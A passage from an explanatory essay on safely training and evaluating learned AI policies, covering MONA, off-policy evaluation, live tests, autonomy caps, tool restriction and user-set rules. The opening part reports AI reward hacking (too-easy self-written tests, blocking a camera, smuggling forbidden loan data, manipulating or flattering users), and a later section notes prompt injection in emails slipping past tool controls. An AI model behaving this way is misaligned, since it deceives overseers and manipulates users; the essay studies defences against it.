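If the overseer knows that B's users are more likely to return, she can approve B and the policy will choose it. But if the policy found a way to bring users back by making them anxious, the extra visits wouldn't raise its reward. Its reward would rise only if the overseer looked at that action and approved it. For the same reason, a meeting assistant wouldn't earn more reward by wearing down the user's resistance to meetings over several months.

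The paper tests this on small tasks where cheating takes more than one step. In one, a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded for passing the tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were too easy. In another, a simulated agent blocked a camera so that it could move more boxes than its designers wanted. In a third, a model reviewing loan applications disguised information it wasn't supposed to use and passed it to itself. Training with MONA prevented these strategies without requiring the researchers to detect the cheating or know in advance what form it would take.

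A policy trained on an overseer's approval can't learn a good plan whose value she fails to see. Spotify's long-term policy beat the old one because it used data from past listeners on which shows people stick with, which few overseers could have guessed. The overseer could study such data before she approves anything. But if she simply approves whichever of the policy's own actions brought people back, the policy again has an incentive to influence users.

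MONA also doesn't protect against cheating that succeeds in one step, such as flattery. If the overseer is the user herself and she likes being told that her report is excellent, the policy will tell her so. *RLHS* addresses this by delaying the judgement until the outcome is known, while MONA fixes the judgement before the policy can influence the outcome. The two are hard to combine fully, because while the overseer waits for the outcome, the policy may change the preferences she will judge it by.

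## Testing a policy and limiting what it may change

Designers need to know how a new policy will behave before many people depend on it, whichever reward they choose. They can estimate its performance from old logs and then try it on a small share of users. Both tests can miss harm, so designers also need limits that training can't change.

### Estimating a new policy from old data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform, using responses logged under an old one. Suppose the meeting assistant can word its suggestions in two ways, A and B. In each of 1,000 logged cases, the old policy chose at random, with probability 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Users accepted 270 of the 900 suggestions worded as A and 50 of the 100 worded as B. The designers want to know what would happen if the assistant always used B.

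Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, compare three ways to answer. The direct method trains a model, $\hat r(s,a)$, to predict the reward of each action in each state. It then averages the predictions for the actions the new policy would choose:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat r(s_i, \pi(s_i)).$$

Here $\pi(s_i)$ is the new policy's choice in case $i$. The simplest model predicts B's average acceptance rate for everyone, so the estimate for "always B" is 0.50.

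Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) needs no model of rewards. It keeps only the cases where the old policy happened to do what the new one would have done, and divides each reward by the old policy's probability of that action, $\beta$:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\mathbb{1}[a_i = \pi(s_i)]}{\beta(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i.$$

These are the same importance weights that correct a policy gradient. Each acceptance of B counts ten times, so the estimated acceptance rate for "always B" is 50 × 10/1,000 = 0.50. For "always A" it is (270/0.9)/1,000 = 0.30.

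The estimate for B is less certain than the estimate for A. For B, each of the 1,000 terms is 10 in 5% of cases and 0 in the rest, which gives a standard error of about 0.07. For A, each term is 1.11 in 27% of cases and 0 in the rest, which gives a standard error of about 0.016. The 95% range is therefore about 0.36 to 0.64 for B and 0.27 to 0.33 for A. B is probably better, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

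The direct method's estimate is only as accurate as its model. Suppose half the cases involved experienced users and half new ones, and the old policy showed B to 18% of the experienced users and 2% of the new ones. Experienced users accepted it 49 times out of 90, and new users once out of 10. A model that ignores the difference between the groups still predicts 0.50. IPS divides each acceptance by the probability that the old policy showed B to that group, and its estimate falls to (49/0.18 + 1/0.02)/1,000 = 0.32. However, 0.05 of that comes from a single new user's acceptance, so this estimate is also fragile.

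The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the log to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\hat r(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + \frac{\mathbb{1}[a_i = \pi(s_i)]}{\beta(a_i \mid s_i)}\,\big(r_i - \hat r(s_i,a_i)\big)\right].$$

The doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the reward model or the old policy's probabilities are right. The table uses the original example, with an assumed true answer of 0.50 and an error added to each of these two inputs.

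| What the designers get wrong | Direct method | IPS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The model predicts 0.40 for B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| They think the old policy showed B 20% of the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

When both errors are present, the doubly robust estimate is still wrong, but by less, because its bias is the product of the two errors. A good model also makes the estimate less noisy. If the model correctly predicts 0.50, the standard error for "always B" falls from 0.07 to 0.05.

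Dudík and colleagues checked this on nine public datasets where the right answers were known. They hid all but one randomly chosen outcome per example and repeated the test 500 times. The IPS and doubly robust estimates were right on average, and the doubly robust ones varied less. The direct method had a much larger bias because its simple model fitted the data poorly.

Policies are harder to evaluate over whole sessions. To weight each reward, Matveev and colleagues multiply the ratios of new to old probabilities for the choices from the start of a listening session up to that reward. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten logged choices, the tenth reward gets a weight of 1,024. They point out that evaluation can be harder than learning, which only has to find a direction of improvement. Evaluation has to estimate how well a new policy performs, even if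 it differs greatly from the old one.

### An estimate of acceptance is not an estimate of benefit

All three formulas correct for the old policy's choice of actions, but not for what the reward leaves out. B might have won because it flattered the user or hid a drawback.

Suppose that a week later the designers count only the acceptances that users haven't undone. For B, 20 of the 50 remain, and for A, 243 of the 270. The same IPS formula now gives 0.20 for B and 0.27 for A, so the order has reversed. The difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, so the designers would need more data to be sure. Even then, they would know which suggestions users keep, which is closer to measuring benefit but still not the same.

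### Levels of autonomy nobody has tried

If the old policy never took an action, such as replying to clients without asking, its logs contain no data on that action, so the IPS formula returns zero regardless of the true reward. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show that the resulting bias is the negative of the reward the new policy would have earned from untried actions.

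This can cause serious errors when rewards are negative. In their example, rewards range from −1 to 0, and a good policy averages −0.1 while a bad one averages −0.7. If the bad policy takes untried actions 60% of the time, and those actions really score −1, the formula counts them as 0 and estimates the bad policy at −0.1 too. A learner could then pick either policy, even with unlimited data. A meeting assistant that scored −1 for every objection and 0 otherwise would have the same flaw. If it had never sent replies on its own, the formula would give that action 0, the best possible score.

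More logs from the same policy don't by themselves reveal the effect of an action that hasn't been tried. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves that, unless someone tries the action, working out its effect requires an assumption that links it to actions already tried.

Sachdeva and colleagues compared three ways to handle untried actions: forbidding them, filling in predicted rewards for them, or allowing only policies that rarely take them. They found the third particularly effective. Unlike a complete ban, it also leaves some room for an untried action that resembles successful ones. *DOLCE* (2025) warns about another common fix, dropping the cases where the old and new policies don't overlap. This makes the estimate more stable, but it then describes a different group of cases, and the dropped ones may be those the designers most wanted to know about.

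A more cautious method gives a range for a policy's average reward. Suppose the policy would act alone on 30% of invitations, and its estimated reward on the other 70% averages 0.5. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the overall average must be between 0.35 and 0.65. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) narrows such ranges by assuming that similar situations bring similar rewards.

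That assumption may be reasonable for a new kind of invitation, but it is much weaker for a new level of autonomy. A person's approval of a draft is little evidence of what happens when nobody sees the draft. The designers have to collect that evidence in small, reversible trials, with the person's permission, as in gated exploration, and they need someone to check the results.

### Live tests and their short horizon

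Matveev and colleagues note that most work on recommenders uses A/B tests to choose between policies. An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old policy or the new one and compares the two groups. It needs no reward model or importance weights, and it can include actions that are missing from the log. But it measures only the outcomes the designers selected, and only while the test runs. This is why the results of OpenAI's live test of the flattering GPT-4o update looked good.

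Running a test for longer can reverse its result. Meta's analytics team, quoted in the blog post *Notifications* (2023), sent some Facebook users only a few notifications for a year. Their usage dropped at first but slowly recovered, and by the end of the year they were using Facebook more than before. If the test had stopped after two weeks, its results would have favoured sending more notifications.

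A better target can also help. Meta (2022) describes an Instagram model that sends a notification only when it is likely to change what the user does, whereas an earlier model only predicted clicks. The new model sent substantially fewer notifications with no fall in engagement.

After release, a company can extend the comparison with a holdback group, a small random share of users who stay on the old policy for months. Suppose the company releases twelve updates in a year, and each raises acceptance by 0.5% in a two-week test. If the gains last and add up, acceptance should end the year about 6% higher than in the holdback group. If acceptance is only 1% higher, most of the gains were temporary or the updates offset one another.

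The comparison has to count users who leave, and it should report results separately for groups that may be vulnerable, because an overall average can hide harm to these users. If the policy retrains every few hours, a two-week test covers dozens of versions, so its result is evidence about the training process and not about the version that users get next.

### Higher reward scores without more engagement

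An experiment at the Chinese online retailer JD.com shows why designers can't rely on the reward score to judge a policy. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the Xu of the Taobao work) describes a model trained to generate product recommendations as short codes. The reward came from the company's existing ranking model, which predicts clicks. For each user, the software generated 50 recommendations and made those that scored above the average of the 50 more likely.

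The first row below is a model trained only to imitate what users had chosen. The others add the reward.

| Training | Predicted-click score | User's real next item in the top ten | Invalid product codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.198 | 11.01% | 0.08% |
| Reward only | 0.216 | 10.39% | 0.89% |
| Fixed mixture of both | 0.239 | 11.06% | 0.59% |

With reward-only training, the score rose while accuracy fell and invalid codes became eleven times as common. The fixed mixture had the highest score of the three and kept its accuracy. In a two-week live test, however, it changed page views by +0.09%, click-through by −0.09% and time spent by +0.01%, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

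The ranking model had learned from products that users had already seen, so it was unreliable on other products. Ranking the 50 candidates by reward moved the product the user chose up by only half a place on average across all examples. The average gain was 11 places when the policy had ranked that product low, and 23 places when the ranking model could also tell it apart from unrelated products, but only 12% of examples met both conditions.

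The team's method, AdaGRPO, uses the reward only in those examples and otherwise imitates users' choices. By the end of training, the real next item was in the top ten 11.63% of the time, and 0.27% of codes were invalid. In its own live test, page views rose by 0.43%, click-through by 0.27% and time spent by 0.23%, all statistically significant. Xu and colleagues caution that the two live tests ran in different weeks against different control groups, so the tests don't directly compare the methods. The AdaGRPO test also lasted only about a week.

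The rise in invalid codes would have been a useful warning even if nobody had known which products users wanted. Designers can track such behaviour separately from the reward, as Cursor did when it noticed that Composer was editing less code. For the meeting assistant, they might track the share of invitations it declines, how many questions it asks and how often it acts at each level. A sudden change isn't always bad, but someone should explain it before the next release.

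### Keeping an update close to the tested policy

When data are scarce, a new policy may score well by luck. One protection is to let it move away from the old policy only as far as the evidence supports. Shashank Gupta's 2025 thesis, *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, does this for ranked lists. In the thesis, a new ranking policy is safe if it performs at least as well as the one already in use.

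The first method maximises a cautious estimate of performance instead of the estimate itself. For a single slot that every user looks at, and leaving out a constant, the formula reduces to

$$\hat V(\pi) - \sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta\, n}\,\sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\beta(a)}}\,,$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that true performance is below the guaranteed minimum. The sum equals 1 if the new policy matches the old one and grows as the two diverge, especially towards actions that the old policy rarely took. In the example with A and B, at $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives:

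| How often the policy shows B | Estimated acceptance | Cautious score, 1,000 cases | Cautious score, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, like the old policy | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 25% | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

With 1,000 cases, the best choice is to show B about a quarter of the time, but with 10,000 cases and the same acceptance rates, it is best to always show B.

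Gupta tested the full version with simulated clicks on three public datasets. Standard IPS needed about 1,100 to 11,000 interactions to match the policy already in use. The cautious method needed 125 to 400 (89–97% fewer), and it did as well as IPS when data was plentiful.

Its guarantee depends on a model of how people click. If that model is wrong, more data make things worse, because the penalty for moving away from the existing policy shrinks while the error remains. A second method, proximal ranking policy optimization (PRPO), limits how much credit a policy can get for moving an item, regardless of the click data. Under a standard measure of ranking quality, moving an item from eighth place to first roughly triples its weight. With a limit of 1.15, the policy gets credit for an increase of only 15%, so there is little to gain from moving the item so far.

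In the harshest test, simulated users tended to click on irrelevant items and avoid relevant ones. The first method's rankings became drastically worse as these clicks accumulated. With PRPO, the largest losses were 10–20%, depending on the dataset, and at the strictest setting performance stayed at the old level after about 400 searches. But that setting also prevents any improvement. In the ordinary tests, Gupta let the limit widen as data accumulated, which allows larger gains but gives up this protection.

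Both methods measure safety against the old policy. If that policy already flatters users, a new one that stays close to it will flatter them too. Small changes can also add up. Ten updates that each raise an item's weight by 15% multiply it by about four. Designers can guard against this drift by comparing each version with a fixed reference policy as well as with the previous version.

### Caps by harm and reversibility

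A penalty in the reward is a weak limit, because a policy will still take the penalized action whenever the estimated gain outweighs the expected penalty. Suppose sending a reply without asking first earns 1 if the reply is right and −20 if it is wrong, while asking first earns 0.5. If the policy's estimated error rate is 1%, the expected reward for sending the reply without asking is 0.79, so the policy sends it. If the true error rate is 10%, the average reward is −1.1.

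A hard cap doesn't depend on the policy's estimate. Separate software checks each proposed action against the autonomy profile and refuses any level that the profile doesn't allow. The learner can't edit the profile or the checking software. For the meeting assistant, the designers might set these caps:

| Action | Possible harm | Can the user reverse it? | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a cancelled meeting | Slight | Yes, at any time | 3: acts alone |
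| Move a weekly chat with a teammate | Small | Yes, with a message | 2: acts while watched |
| Decline a client's invitation | Serious | Not once the client has read it | 1: asks first |
| Withdraw from a job interview | Severe | Probably not | 0: the human does it |

Below the cap, the level can still change with experience, but it should rise slowly and fall quickly, because a level that is too low adds some extra prompts, while one that is too high can let an error happen again without anyone checking. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% would have only about a 5% chance of handling 300 cases without an error, so the designers might require 300 error-free cases before it can ask for a higher level. If users notice only half the errors, it would need about 600 cases without a reported error, or an independent check of a sample. One serious error should lower the level at once.

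A clean record also applies only to the version of the policy that produced it. If the policy retrains every few hours, the designers can't wait for 300 new cases each time. They can instead run each new version on a fixed set of past cases and lower its level of autonomy if it behaves differently on the risky ones.

Users' explicit settings need the same protection. If a user blocks Friday afternoons and then accepts three meetings in a row at that time, the assistant may ask whether she wants to change the rule. It shouldn't infer that she has dropped the rule, since the meetings may have been exceptions.

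### Learning which tools an agent needs

An experimental system from April 2026 combines a learned policy with fixed rules of this kind. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, studied OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents. OpenClaw gives an agent at least 15 tools in every session, including the ability to run commands on the computer, even when the agent only has to summarise a document, which needs one tool.

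Their system, AgentWarden, learns which tools to show the agent for each type of task. The state is the task type and a trust level for the account. The action is a yes or no for each of 17 tools, and the reward is

$$R = 1.0 \times \text{success} - 0.3 \times (1 - \text{share of shown tools used}) - 5.0 \times \text{blocked calls}.$$

The reward is 0.72 if the agent finishes a task with one tool out of 15, and 0.775 if it does so with one out of four. Hiding unneeded tools therefore raises the reward slightly, while hiding a tool that the task needs lowers it much more. One blocked call cancels out the reward from several successes.

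The fixed rules apply after the policy has chosen. The agent never gets the tools that start other agents, and it gets the command tool only when the trust level is at least 4 out of 5. A separate filter then inspects every tool call before it runs and blocks dangerous ones, whatever the policy has learned.

In a comparison on 100 tasks, the full system showed the agent an average of 4.5 tools. Replacing the learned policy with hand-written rules raised the average to 5.8, and an agent with no controls had 13.0. The hand-written rules therefore account for most of the reduction, and learning added a modest improvement. Removing the filter did not change how efficiently the agent used its tools, but nothing would then have stopped a dangerous call.

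The filter also made mistakes. In a larger test of 447 calls, it blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files. Of 100 harmful requests in that test, the filter blocked 38, the language model refused 54, and 8 got through.

AgentWarden limits the kinds of harm an agent can do by restricting its tools, but it doesn't control how the agent uses the tools that remain. It therefore did little against attacks hidden in the emails and files an agent reads. On AgentDojo, a standard test of such attacks, it lowered their success rate only from 90.3% to 88.9%. An agent that needs to send email for its task keeps that tool, and a hidden instruction can make it send the wrong thing.

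### When users write the rules

Users could also set the limits themselves, which would spare them a long series of prompts. Yan tested this in August 2026, in the experiment with 18 everyday actions, 7 of them excessive. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first and referred the doubtful ones to the participants, including all seven excessive ones. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

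| Design | Excessive actions blocked | Approval rate when the agent asked |
|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| AI model reviews first | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User writes rules | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approving each action and 14.5 points less than the model's review in the final sample of 113 people. The second difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned the later recruits only to the rules group, so the final sample was not fully randomised. The gaps were larger in the initial randomised sample of 94 people, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 of those people had written rules.

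The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Most of the excessive actions therefore triggered a prompt that asked participants to decide, and they approved two thirds of those. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, users approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Why these participants approved so much is less clear. Those who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, so the prompts went to more permissive people. That can't explain the whole gap, because when all excessive actions are counted, including those a rule settled, 60% went ahead in the rules group, compared with 40% when users decided on each action. Perhaps their rules made people feel protected. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how much they had blocked.

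The experiment simulated a single day with no real consequences, and its four categories were broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked a ride to the airport that the user had asked for, so "ask" was a sensible choice. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one particular person, and a short countdown before reversible actions. A "never" rule for private information would not have blocked anything the user had asked for, because every action in that category went beyond the task. Even so, 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask" for it and only 10 chose "never". A company that wants a firm limit on serious harm therefore can't rely on users to set it.

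### Can users tell whether an update helped?

Users might reject a bad update if they could compare it with the old version. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested this in *Assessing Policy Updates* with 280 people and a simple game in which a software agent collects coloured balls and avoids lava. Participants watched the agent play and corrected its moves. From a small set of trained policies, the software then picked the one that best matched their corrections. Participants saw the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. They repeated this five times.

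The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent worse. In a comparison group that got every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the score on the game board where the participant had given the corrections, but only 65% improved the average score across 18 boards.

This difference made the choice of demonstration important. When an update had not improved the agent overall, people who saw both versions on the board they had just corrected made the right choice 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who saw the board where the two versions' scores differed most. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, and the first group felt better able to see how their feedback had changed the agent.

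The researchers could find the most revealing board because they knew how many points everything was worth. A real assistant has no such score, but it can find cases where the old and new versions would act differently. Before an update, the meeting assistant could show the user five recent invitations that the new version would have handled differently, including some unlike those she had corrected. She could keep the old version if she preferred its choices. Even with the best demonstrations in the experiment, people misjudged more than a quarter of the updates that hadn't helped, so her choice can't replace the other tests.
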